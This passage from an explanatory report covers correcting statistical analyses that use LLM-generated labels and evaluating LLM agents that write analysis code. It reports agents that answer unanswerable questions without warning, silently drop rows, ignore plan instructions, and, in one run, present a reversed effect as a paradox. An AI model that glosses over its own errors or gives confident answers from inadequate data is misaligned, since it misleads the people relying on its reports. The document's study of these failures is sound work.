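The proof assumes that the LLM's predictions do not depend on the texts in the analysis. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the intervals are too narrow if the model was trained on the same observations. The retailer should therefore hold out the 200 human-labelled complaints and develop the prompt on others. The software packages dsl, ppi_py and ipd implement such corrections (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026, *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*).

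### Design-based supervised learning

Many analyses need a regression with several explanatory variables, and the people who label texts often read more of some kinds than of others. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, handle both cases by giving every text a corrected label, which they call a pseudo-outcome:

pseudo-outcome = *g* + (*R* / π) × (*Y* − *g*)

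*R* is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the analyst selected that text for human labelling. *g* is an ordinary supervised model's prediction of the human label, based on the LLM's label and any other columns.

The retailer now has 2,200 complaints per channel, of which a person has read 200, so π is 1/11. The LLM labelled 75 emails in the human sample late delivery, and the employee agreed with 54 of those labels. The model therefore predicts *g* = 54/75 = 0.72 for every email with that label.

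| Email that the LLM labelled late delivery | Pseudo-outcome |
|---|---|
| Nobody has read it | 0.72 |
| The employee agrees | 0.72 + 11 × (1 − 0.72) = 3.80 |
| The employee disagrees | 0.72 + 11 × (0 − 0.72) = −7.20 |

Averaged over the random selection, the pseudo-outcome for each email equals its true label, even though a value such as −7.20 makes no sense as a label for a single email. For an email about late delivery, the average is 1/11 × 3.80 + 10/11 × 0.72 = 1. For any other email, it is 1/11 × (−7.20) + 10/11 × 0.72 = 0. The *g* terms cancel for any value of *g*, so a poor prediction widens the interval without biasing the estimate. The analyst then regresses the pseudo-outcomes on the explanatory variables as if they were ordinary data, with standard errors that allow for their large spread.

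The program computes *g* by cross-fitting, which splits the texts as cross-validation does, so no text's own human label affects its *g*.

The probability π can differ between texts. To study a rare category, the retailer could have an employee read one in four of the complaints that the LLM assigned to it and one in fifty of the rest, with weights of 4 and 50. But π must not be zero for any text. If the employee reads only complaints that the LLM assigned to the category, they will never see the ones it missed.

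Egami and colleagues simulated a regression with labels that were 90% accurate, and only 40% of the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true value. They also tested real data, and the table shows three of those tasks. Each task was to estimate how common each category is from about 500 texts, using an open LLM from 2023 and 100 human labels. Each cell gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value, followed by the typical error in percentage points.

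| Task and LLM accuracy | LLM labels only | Human labels only | Design-based supervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation (78%) | 0.6%, 9.2 | 94.8%, 5.0 | 96.2%, 4.3 |
| Emotion (70%) | 67.2%, 2.9 | 94.2%, 3.7 | 94.0%, 3.2 |
| Toxicity (57%) | 0.0%, 34.9 | 94.8%, 5.0 | 94.8%, 4.9 |

On toxicity, where the LLM was little better than chance, the correction still gave valid intervals but gained almost nothing over human labels. On emotion, the uncorrected labels had the smallest typical error, but a third of their intervals did not contain the true value.

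In another test, GPT-3 labelled whether bills in the US Congress were about the economy, and a regression related the label to three traits of the legislator. The correction reduced the typical error by 14% compared with human labels alone, and by 31% when the prompt contained five examples.

The method applies when the labels are the outcome of the regression and the collection of texts is complete from the start. If the retailer uses the label as an explanatory variable, for example to test whether customers who complain about damage leave more often, it needs a different correction.

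### How often the conclusion changes

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much uncorrected errors matter in practice. Their 37 labelling tasks came from 21 social-science datasets and included classifying sentences from UK party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen LLMs, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, produced 13 million labels using five to seven prompts per task.

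The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses of the kind a social scientist might pose. For each one, they split a dataset in two, for example into Conservative and Labour manifestos or into tweets with and without the word "Trump", and checked whether a label was more common in one part. They ran a logistic regression on the human labels, which gave the reference answer at the 5% significance level, and another regression on the LLM's labels.

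| | Wrong conclusions | False positives | Missed differences | Reversed differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.6% | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.3% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% |
| Random labels | 52.6% | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% |

The first column is half the sum of the other three, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. Random labels produced far fewer false positives than GPT-4o did, because random mistakes fall equally on both groups. GPT-4o's 26% false positive rate suggests that its mistakes often differ between groups, as the LLM's did on the retailer's emails. Even when GPT-4o correctly found a difference, its estimate of the size was off by 41% on average.

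These rates measure disagreement with the human-label regression, which is also uncertain. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the LLM's labels give 0.06, this counts as a missed difference, although the two analyses hardly differ. Baumann and colleagues report that their estimates stayed largely stable when they allowed for this uncertainty. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and were limited to answers of at most 20 tokens, without reasoning. Later LLMs probably make fewer errors, but the gains from size were already diminishing in this study. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters reduced Llama's rate of wrong conclusions only from 36.6% to 31.6%.

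### What predicted the wrong conclusions

Results close to the significance threshold were the least reliable. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the LLM's labels produced a false positive in nearly 70% of cases. Error rates were still substantial far from the threshold, so even a very small p-value from LLM labels, such as the retailer's 3 in a million, does not rule out an error.

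Rates of wrong conclusions also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on political ideology, factuality and the framing of tweets. More accurate labels usually led to fewer wrong conclusions, but on one task, labels with an F1 score of 93% still led to wrong conclusions in half of the tests. Agreement between human coders did not predict the rate of wrong conclusions, so a researcher can't justify using an LLM by pointing out that people find the task easy.

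Baumann and colleagues fitted a regression to rank these factors, but it explained only 15% of the variation. Whether the test found a significant difference accounted for 57% of the explained variation, the task for 21%, distance from the threshold for 10%, the F1 score for 8% and the wording of the prompt for less than 1%. The figure for prompts understates their importance, because a better prompt raises the F1 score, which the regression counts separately.

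### Fewer false positives, more misses

The study also compared 21 ways of adding 25 to 1,000 human labels. Replacing some of the LLM's labels with human ones left the false positive rate at 30% to 38%. Design-based supervised learning reduced the rate considerably. Confidence-driven inference, a related method that asks people to label the texts the LLM probably got wrong, reduced it to the intended 5% with 100 human labels. Using the 100 human labels alone gave a rate of about 10%.

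The corrected methods missed real differences more often than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points. In the retailer's case, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.5 points, so it would detect a true difference of 7 points only about half the time. Human labels alone would detect it about a third of the time. Analyses using the uncorrected labels find differences more often because their standard error leaves out the labelling errors.

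With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone worked best on average and reduced wrong conclusions to about 20%. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend human labels alone, or confidence-driven inference, when a false discovery would have serious consequences. They suggest the uncorrected mixture when missing a real effect would be worse, as in a replication. This second recommendation is hard to accept because the uncorrected mixture has a false-positive rate of at least 30%, and a replication is meant to test whether an effect is real.

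Baumann and colleagues' finding that human labels beat the corrected methods conflicts with the gains Egami and colleagues measured. This may be partly because Egami and colleagues measured the size of the error, while Baumann and colleagues measured agreement on significance. Baumann and colleagues also turned tasks with as many as 48 categories into yes-or-no questions, which makes many of the categories rare, and LLM labels add little to a human sample for rare categories.

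### Keeping the probabilities

An LLM can give a probability for every category instead of one label. A complaint with 0.51 for late delivery and 0.49 for damaged goods gets the same label as one with 0.99 and 0.01, but an employee is much more likely to disagree with the label on the first. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tested whether the extra information improves a corrected regression. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B, without reasoning, gave category probabilities for news sentences, online comments and reports of protest events. Wang and Li ran each regression with the probabilities and again with only the most probable category.

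The table gives the typical error of the regression coefficients for Claude Sonnet 5, in percentage points. The human labels cover 300 comments and 450 protest events.

| Method | Hate speech in comments | Type of protest event |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 5.23 | 5.19 |
| Single labels, prediction-powered correction | 5.67 | 5.34 |
| Probabilities, prediction-powered correction | 4.84 | 4.38 |
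| Probabilities, design-based correction | 4.66 | 4.09 |
| Probabilities, no correction | 5.16 | 3.46 |

With single labels, the prediction-powered correction did worse than ignoring the LLM, a problem that *PPI++* addresses with its weight. Using probabilities instead reduced the prediction-powered correction's error by 3% to 21% across the three models and three datasets. Probabilities reduced the design-based correction's error by only 0.6% to 4%, probably because its supervised model already learns how reliable each label is. Using probabilities saved 6% to 12% of the human labels on news sentences and 7% to 11% on protest events at the smaller budgets. It saved little or nothing on comments for two of the three models.

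Five people had labelled each news sentence, so Wang and Li could check why this worked. When an LLM labelled a sentence as factual or as the writer's opinion, more of the five people tended to choose the same label if the LLM had stated a higher probability. There was no such pattern for sentences it labelled as mixed.

The uncorrected probabilities gave the smallest error on protest events, so some 2026 LLMs label some tasks accurately enough to need no correction. But a researcher cannot know in advance whether this holds for a given model and task. On the news sentences, Qwen3-32B's uncorrected probabilities had an error of 16.80 points, compared with 12.35 for the human labels alone. A researcher needs the human-labeled sample to tell the two cases apart, and can then apply the correction without collecting more human labels.

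### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Correction does not stop a researcher, or an agent that searches over analyses, from trying prompts until one gives the desired answer. Baumann and colleagues found that at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. With only the seven best models, false positives were still possible for 69.7% of the hypotheses without one.

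Researchers usually guard against p-hacking by preregistering, which means publishing the analysis plan before they collect the data. This offers less protection when the data come from an LLM that is already available, because a researcher could try many prompts and then preregister the one that gives the result they want. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers settle the prompt and settings on current models, publish them with a precise rule for which future models qualify, and run the analysis on the first qualifying model released afterwards.

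They tested the idea on two tasks where they knew there was nothing to find. In one, models judged whether each of 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, had been written by AI. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories about half the time. A combination of prompt and settings counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

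The researchers tried 11 combinations on 20 models. On the reviews, 17 of 23 hacks (74%) failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 (73%) on the diaries. They also followed their own protocol, preregistering on 25 March 2026. Grok 4.20 became the first qualifying model six days later, and six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on it.

On the diaries, the baseline for these percentages is 24%, since 44 of the 184 valid combinations of model and settings passed the 53% mark. A combination that had passed on one model passed on the next 27% of the time, so searching for a hack gave almost no advantage on a new model. This supports the protocol and suggests that most of these hacks were small chance fluctuations. Only two of the 184 reached 59%, the mark that Thomas and colleagues give for significance at the 5% level, and neither carried over. On the reviews, about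 12% of combinations counted as hacks but 26% of hacks carried over, so some prompts did mislead successive models.

The protocol did not make real effects harder to find. When the researchers resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, the next model confirmed the effect about as often as a second run on the same model. The median wait for a new qualifying model was about 10 days.

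Preregistration removes the benefit of searching, but it leaves the labelling errors in place. If every LLM mislabels emails that mention a delivery date, the retailer's false 7-point difference will appear with the next model too, and only human labels can correct it.

### What LLM labels add to a human sample

Researchers need a human-labelled sample anyway to check the LLM, and if they choose it at random, they can also use it to correct the regression. The LLM's labels are then worth using whenever they narrow the interval enough to justify their price, which is low. Labelling the retailer's 4,400 complaints with Claude Haiku 4.5 would cost $2.20 at the February 2026 price. Those labels replace 150 extra human labels per channel, which would cost $111 at Mathur and colleagues' estimate of 37 cents each.

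The 2026 evidence supports this use of LLM labels. In all nine comparisons by Wang and Li, using LLM probabilities with the design-based correction reduced the error by 8% to 21% compared with using the same human labels alone. Since errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, this is equivalent to adding roughly 20% to 60% more human labels. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time.

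Once an LLM has labeled a few thousand texts, a more accurate LLM helps more than more labels. If the retailer had 100,000 LLM labels per channel instead of 2,000, its corrected interval would shrink only from ±6.8 to ±6.1 points, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels. Halving the LLM's error rates would shrink the interval to ±5.2 points. Both corrections also work with a trained classifier's labels, so the retailer can use whichever model labels its complaints more accurately.

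Wang and Li point out that the correction cannot remove errors in the human labels. If the employee who reads the emails, like the LLM, treats a passing mention of a delivery date as a complaint about lateness, the average gap between the employee's labels and the LLM's will be close to zero, and the false 7-point difference will remain after the correction.

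## Language models that write and run the analysis code

When an LLM writes a script and a computer runs it, the arithmetic is correct, and most remaining mistakes are in what the script calculates. In 2026 tests, agents with Python answered simple questions about a table well and recovered most published regression results from a description of the method. They were much less reliable at finding which columns affect an outcome, and they seldom stopped when the question could not be answered from the data. These agents often fit a supervised model themselves, so the retailer still has to decide who checks the choice of rows, columns and method.

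### The loop and the errors it leaves

Suppose the retailer uploads its complaints file with a description of the columns and asks whether late deliveries make customers leave. The controller program sends the question and the description to the LLM, which writes a few lines of Python to print the first rows and count the blanks. The program runs this code and adds the output to the prompt. The LLM then picks a method, such as a logistic regression of leaving on days late, and writes the code to fit it. If the code crashes, the program adds the error message to the prompt and the LLM writes a new version. The LLM then uses the results to write a report, concluding, for example, that each extra day of delay raises the odds of leaving by 22%.

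Running code prevents arithmetic mistakes in long additions, and error messages reveal misspelt column names. Neither helps if the script runs without errors but answers a different question from the one asked.

| Error | Example from the complaints file |
|---|---|
| Wrong variable | The script counts days from dispatch instead of days after the promised date. |
| Wrong population | It treats customers whose six months have not yet passed as having stayed. |
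| Ignored survey weights | It averages a survey that over-represents some customers as if it were a simple random sample. |
| Wrong method | It treats ten complaints from one customer as ten independent customers, so the confidence interval is too narrow. |
| Overstated conclusion | It reports that delays make customers leave, although remote customers may get late parcels and also have other reasons to leave. |

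Survey weights correct for groups that a survey over-represents. Suppose the retailer surveys 500 customers who order by app and 500 who order by phone, although 80% of all customers use the app. If 70% of app customers and 40% of phone customers are satisfied, the plain average is 55%. Each app customer should count 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 times and each phone customer 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 times, which gives a weighted average of 64%. A script that ignores the weight column returns 55%, even though its arithmetic is correct.

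### Survey estimates and a simple test

In *Trusting your LLM*, Dotter and Shao (2026) of Mathematica, a US policy research company, tested whether LLMs handle survey weights. They wrote 35 questions about individual records from the American Community Survey, a large US government survey. Some questions required weighted population estimates and others required estimates of causal effects. The LLMs answered either by reasoning alone, without the data, or by writing and running Python on the records.

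Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026), in a summary with the same title, report that models reasoning without code often made errors large enough to change a decision. With code, ChatGPT 5.1 got every causal question right, but not every population estimate. Across models, accuracy ranged from 75% to 92% on descriptive questions and varied more on causal questions. Poorly labelled variables and ambiguous documentation made every model perform worse.

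A model without the records can only recall or guess the answer, so comparing the two conditions shows the value of data and code together, not code alone. The results with code are more informative, since even the best model missed about one descriptive question in twelve. With only 35 questions, a few different answers would change these percentages noticeably. Mathematica also sells help with validating such systems, so it benefits from the finding that they need validation.

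Staudt (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Statistical Software?*, gave seven LLMs survey data on 134 Swiss schoolchildren and asked whether riding a kick scooter was associated with knee pain. All seven chose the right method, the chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if the two were unrelated. Of the 134 children, 20 did not ride and 69 had no knee pain, so the expected number of non-riders without pain is 20 × 69 / 134 = 10.3, compared with 14 observed.

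Dividing each squared difference by the expected count and adding the four results gives 3.22, with a p-value of 0.07. R and Python first subtract 0.5 from each difference, an adjustment called Yates' correction, which gives 2.41 and a p-value of 0.12. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reported the uncorrected result. The correction was the only numerical difference between their results and the software's, and neither p-value is below 0.05, though Staudt concludes that none of the models can replace statistical software. The other four models got the number of children wrong, which a line of code would have prevented.

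Exam questions test knowledge of methods more broadly. *Beyond Accuracy* (McGee, Smith and Cabrera, 2026) tested 15 LLMs on 73 multiple-choice statistics questions without code, and scores ranged from 55% to 78%. The scores understate what the models know because 24 questions required reading an image and some depended on earlier answers that the prompt left out.

### Finding an effect that nobody has pointed out

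Real analyses often begin with a vague question, such as what drives satisfaction. *SLEUTHBENCH* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez et al., 2026) tested how LLMs handle such questions by planting patterns in six public tables of 1,000 rows each. One program changed some values, a second checked that the pattern was detectable, and a third computed the answer. Because the values had changed, an LLM could not get the answer by recalling the original table. Of the 140 questions, 76 were about data quality, such as which column marks the corrupted rows. The other 64 asked how columns affect the outcome.

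Six LLMs answered all 140 questions with a Python tool. An answer counted only if it was fully correct, with a tolerance of 5% for numbers.

| Accuracy, % | All questions | How columns shape the outcome | Data quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.0 | 71.9 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.0 | 51.6 | 85.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67.1 | 45.3 | 85.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.7 | 34.4 | 82.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.3 | 29.7 | 84.2 |
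| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.7 | 18.8 | 77.6 |
| All six | 64.6 | 41.9 | 83.8 |

The models were about equally good at spotting faulty data but differed greatly on the second kind of question, which requires choosing both the columns and the procedure. In one planted pattern, the outcome peaks at a middle value of some column. For example, if customers who get 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 reminder emails a month have average satisfaction scores of 2, 4, 5, 4 and 2, the correlation between emails and satisfaction is exactly zero. A script that ranks columns by correlation would put the emails column last.

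The models' accuracy also depended on wording. On questions about how columns affect the outcome, they got 51.0% right when the question named the statistical pattern and 32.8% right when it described the same problem in business language.

Jia and colleagues then gave the models a second tool with ready-made summaries of each table, including the output of an explainable boosting machine. This supervised model is made of boosted trees that each use only one column or one pair of columns, so an analyst can plot the effect of each column or pair. Accuracy on the weak category rose from 41.9% to 68.0%, and from 32.8% to 65.1% with business wording. Data-quality scores hardly changed. GPT-5.6 Sol gained least, from 71.9% to 78.1%. Five of the six researchers list an affiliation with a company called Intelligible, and one of them, Rich Caruana, helped to develop explainable boosting machines.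 The comparison still suggests that these LLMs were better at reading a fitted supervised model than at choosing one to fit.

### Tables that cannot answer the question

Every question in those tests had an answer. In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) also tested models on questions that the data could not answer. They took questions that a spreadsheet or data file could answer and made 2,340 altered versions. Some alterations removed or contradicted the necessary evidence, for example by deleting a column, giving two different columns the same heading, or recording two values for the same fact. Others left the answer unchanged, for example by shuffling rows, converting units or splitting a table in two.

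Eight LLMs used Python to analyze the altered files. On the unanswerable questions, a reply earned 1 point if it declined to answer or asked for clarification for the right reason, and half a point if it mentioned the problem but still gave a speculative answer. The second column of the table shows how often a harmless change made a model fail a question it had answered correctly.

| Model | Average score on unanswerable questions | Correct answers lost after a harmless change |
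|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24.2% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 14.9% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.6% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.2% | 13.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.0% | 12.0% |

Even GPT-5.5 gave an answer without a valid warning about two-thirds of the time. On average, the models scored 16.5% at noticing missing information and 0.5% at noticing contradictions. If the retailer's file has two columns headed "date", an agent will almost certainly pick one and carry on. Shi and colleagues found that scores improved but stayed low when they added warnings about such problems to the prompt.

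The scoring is strict about stated assumptions. A reply that included "I took the first date column to be the order date" would earn half a point at most, though the same note from a human analyst might be enough for many purposes. More importantly, about three-quarters of the failures that Shi and colleagues examined showed no sign of a problem.

Among the harmless changes, adding rows explicitly marked as not being observations, such as a row of test data in the retailer's file, was the most damaging for every model. Shuffling rows or columns did relatively little harm. Column order doesn't affect a script that refers to columns by name, but shuffling columns often changed the decisions of LLMs that read the table as text.

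### Sound plans and faulty code

*TrustDABench* compares final answers, while *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), from University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital, follows an analysis stage by stage. In it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reanalysed a published study of 7,802 eyes treated for a common cause of sight loss. The original data and code were public, so the researchers could compare every step with a known answer.

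In nine runs, Claude received only the clinical aims, wrote a statistical plan and carried it out. All nine plans named the right methods, including the Cox model, a regression for the time until an event. But seven of the nine scripts silently excluded 184 of the 5,978 eyes from the analysis of the first outcome, because they used a strict inequality at a cut-off, the equivalent of writing "more than" for "at least". The quality of the plan did not predict the quality of the code. One of the most detailed plans said to leave the number of injections out of the model, but the script included it.

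In nine further runs, Claude received a detailed plan written by the researchers. One run failed completely, and seven of the other eight included the right number of eyes. The plan again said not to adjust for the number of injections and explained why, but the scripts adjusted for it. Injections accumulate during the treatment under study, so adjusting for them can distort an estimate, as adjusting for birthweight did in the smoking example.

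The published hazard ratio was 1.43, meaning that at any moment, eyes that could read five more letters at the start were reaching good vision at a 43% higher rate. Four of the eight completed runs gave 1.43 or 1.44, but the other four gave 1.22 to 1.26. In one of these faulty runs, a script split the data into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. That run also reversed the direction of another effect, which Claude's summary explained as a paradox.

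No script checked the Cox model's main assumption, that the hazard ratio between groups stays constant over time. When the researchers later asked for this check, 17 of 18 runs did it. The published human analysis had not dealt with violations of this assumption either.

Estimates of the median time to each outcome were nearly identical in all 17 completed runs, and the reported numbers almost always matched the output of the code. Memorisation does not seem to explain the results, because Claude could recall the published figure of 5,978 eyes when asked without the data, but its scripts still produced 5,794. The study covers one dataset and one model, and the data were already clean, so messier files could cause further errors.

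### Rebuilding published results

Agents did better when the specification came from a published paper. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues used 48 economics and political science papers whose results other researchers had already reproduced. One LLM extracted a description of each paper's methods, leaving out the results. An agent then used this description and the original data to write code that would fill in empty copies of the paper's tables. The agent never saw the paper or its code, and the researchers checked the logs for attempts to find them.

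The table shows four of the seven combinations of LLM and controller program. Guessing that every coefficient is positive would get the sign right 68% of the time.

| Controller program and LLM | Coefficients with the right sign | Time per paper | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 91.2% | 35 minutes | $7.54 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 12 minutes | not reported |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 19 minutes | $3.62 |
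| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.4 | 78.0% | 8 minutes | $1.11 |

The same LLM got between 78% and 91% of the signs right, depending on the program that ran it. Over 80% of the best agent's coefficients fell within the original 95% confidence interval, and 43% were within 2% of the published value. These percentages count only the coefficients that the agent produced. The best agent produced 81% of the published coefficients, so it got the right sign for about 74% of all published coefficients.

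An LLM traced the sources of the discrepancies and attributed the largest share to papers that did not describe their methods fully, and the second largest to the agents' own errors. One paper, for example, did not mention that its dataset coded Democrats as 200, and an agent assumed the code was 100. The agents did no worse on five papers published after the models' training data ended than on five earlier ones, which is some evidence against memorisation. However, people had already reproduced all 48 papers, so the results may not extend to poorly documented studies. Repeated runs also often gave different coefficients.

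These results are much better than those of a large experiment with 2024 models. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published paper using the original code, look for errors in that code and propose two further checks. Human-only teams worked without AI, AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked, and AI-led teams passed the files to ChatGPT and followed its guidance without reading the paper, data or code themselves.

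| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good checks | 29 of 33 | 30 of 35 | 22 of 35 |

The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o between February and November 2024, so the 37% reflects the models of that time. The agents in the study by Kohler and colleagues had a harder task because they had to write the code themselves. The comparison between the first two columns may stay relevant for longer. ChatGPT did not help experienced researchers reproduce results, and the teams that used it found fewer than half as many major errors as those that did not. The difference in minor errors was not statistically significant. Brodeur and colleagues did not test whether these results would hold with current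 models.

### Finding mistakes in other people's studies

*Large language models outdid people at finding methodological errors in clinical studies* (Gomenyuk, 2026), a Russian news report, describes an October 2026 experiment led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California. Fifteen LLMs reviewed clinical papers containing 14 types of methodological error. Their average detection rates ranged from 53% to 99%, compared with about 27% for human reviewers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99%, GPT-6.1 Sol 94% and GPT-6 Luna 86%.

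One set of papers came from an earlier study with 607 human reviewers, and the models might have seen it in training, so the researchers added a second set based on trials published in 2026. Two other Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, judged the reviews against a fixed list of errors without knowing who had written each review. The judges come from the same developer as the top scorer, but the fixed list limits the room for favouritism. A detection rate does not count false alarms, which take up a reader's time.

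LLMs also write good general reviews. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI reviews were better than reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they constructed. The reviews were judged by an AI model and by people who had edited journals. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that both the model and the people usually favoured the AI's review. King and Worthington cite two other 2026 comparisons with conflicting results. Human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points on 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, while editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

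The strong detection results are consistent with the weak ones on altered tables, because a reviewer is told to look for faults and an agent is told to produce an answer. The eye study supports this explanation, since Claude ran the missing checks when asked. The retailer could therefore have an LLM review an analysis as a separate step. The review has to include the script and the number of rows left after each filter. A reviewer who read only the report could not have discovered the 184 missing eyes, because the plan was sound and the fault was in one line of code.

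### Who checks the specification

If the retailer asks an agent which customers will leave, the agent may well write a script that fits LightGBM to the 600 labelled complaints, so the trees make the predictions. A held-out test exposes many of the agent's bad choices, but not the use of a column that reveals the outcome. Suppose employees record a "farewell voucher" only after a customer closes their account. The test rows include this column too, so the test error is misleadingly low, but the column will be blank for every customer the model is later used on.

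An estimate, such as the effect of delays on leaving, has no held-out answer to compare it with, so someone who understands the question has to read the specification. For the retailer, that means checking how the script defines "late", how many rows each filter removes, which columns are in the regression formula and whether the survey weights are used. Someone who writes the regression makes these choices consciously, but someone who uses an agent has to find them in the script. According to the eye study, checking line by line can take substantial time.

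The retailer can prevent some errors by making the choices in advance. It can write "five or more days late" instead of "over five days late", name the weight column, list the variables to leave out and ask the model to check the method's assumptions. Instructions alone are not enough, since the scripts in the eye study included a variable that the plan had excluded.

Running the agent again does not expose a mistake that every run makes. In the eye study, all six runs in two of Claude's three modes excluded the same 184 eyes. An employee who independently counted the eligible rows would have noticed the exclusion at once.

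## Repeated runs and steered conclusions

An agent that analyses the same file twice may reach different conclusions, even with the same prompt and LLM. Much of the difference comes from choices that a competent analyst could also have made, and independent human teams disagree for the same reason. In 2026 tests, agents produced the result they were pushed toward under some kinds of pressure but not others. An analysis can now cost less than two dollars, so a researcher can run many to measure how much the conclusion depends on the choices made in each run, but can also keep only the run that gives the desired answer.

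### Three sources of variation

An LLM usually picks each token by a weighted random draw, so two runs can produce different scripts. The provider may also replace the LLM with a new version. Most questions allow several defensible methods, whoever does the analysis. A fixed supervised pipeline, such as a saved script that fits a logistic regression to the 600 labelled complaints, removes only part of this variation.

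| Source of variation | Example | Effect of a fixed supervised pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The same prompt produces two different scripts | Removes it, if any random steps have a fixed seed |
| Model version | The provider updates the LLM between two analyses | Removes it, if the analyst keeps the same software versions |
| Choice of method | One analyst counts complaints and another counts complaints per order | Shares it |

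Suppose complaints rose from 5,000 to 6,000 in a year while orders rose from 100,000 to 150,000. Complaints grew by 20%, but complaints per order fell by 20%, from 5% to 4%. An analyst judging whether service is getting worse could defend either measure. A fixed script gives the same answer every time only because its author chose one measure.

A fixed seed makes a result repeatable without making it more certain. In the citation-intent study, the same classifier's score changed with its random starting point, and a fixed seed would have shown only one of those scores. Likewise, the retailer can save an agent's script and get the same number from it every time, but this doesn't show what script the agent would have written on a second run.

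### The same prompt, run again

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, gave six LLMs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a task that a junior analyst might do. The data were twelve years of public appointment records from New Brunswick, Canada. Each LLM had to combine the yearly files, identify reappointments, calculate each department's reappointment rate, regress that rate on the number of appointments and plot the result. Cui and Alexander ran every combination of LLM, four temperatures and two prompt styles ten times, for 480 attempts in total.

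The finished files almost always had the right format, but runs with identical settings often produced different numbers, even at a temperature of zero. That setting should remove the randomness, but rounding differences on the provider's computers can still change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

Most of the differences came from how the scripts prepared the data. Scripts sorted the records differently, which changed which appointment counted as a person's first, and they handled missing department names differently. The regression slopes therefore fell into clusters and differed in sign as well as size. Most runs matched the human analyst's finding of no significant relationship, but a few would have led to the opposite conclusion. The LLMs wrote their code without seeing its output, so agents that can inspect and revise their work might vary less. Such agents still vary,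 as Claude's runs did in the eye study.

In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) asked models 41 questions from University of Edinburgh statistics courses, 100 times each, and scored every reply for finishing the task, getting the right answer and supplying working code. Their measure of instability is 0 if all 100 replies score the same and close to 1 if about half succeed completely and half fail. For GPT-4o, it was 0 on easy data-preparation questions, 0.99 on charts of medium difficulty and 1.00 on hard questions about supervised learning. These figures are weak evidence about current agents because the models tested were OpenAI's from 2024 and 2025, and the 41 questions were spread over many types and three difficulty levels, so each figure is based on only a few questions.

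The number of repeats an analyst needs depends on how rare the less common conclusion is. If two conclusions are equally likely, five runs will all agree only about 6% of the time. If a different conclusion appears in one run in ten, the chance of not seeing it is 59% with five runs and 12% with twenty.

### Human teams disagree too

In 2018 Silberzahn and colleagues published the results of 29 teams that had analysed the same data on whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. In 2022 Breznau and colleagues reported on 73 teams that tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Menkveld and colleagues gave 164 finance teams the same record of futures trades and six hypotheses to test. The spread between teams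 was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis.

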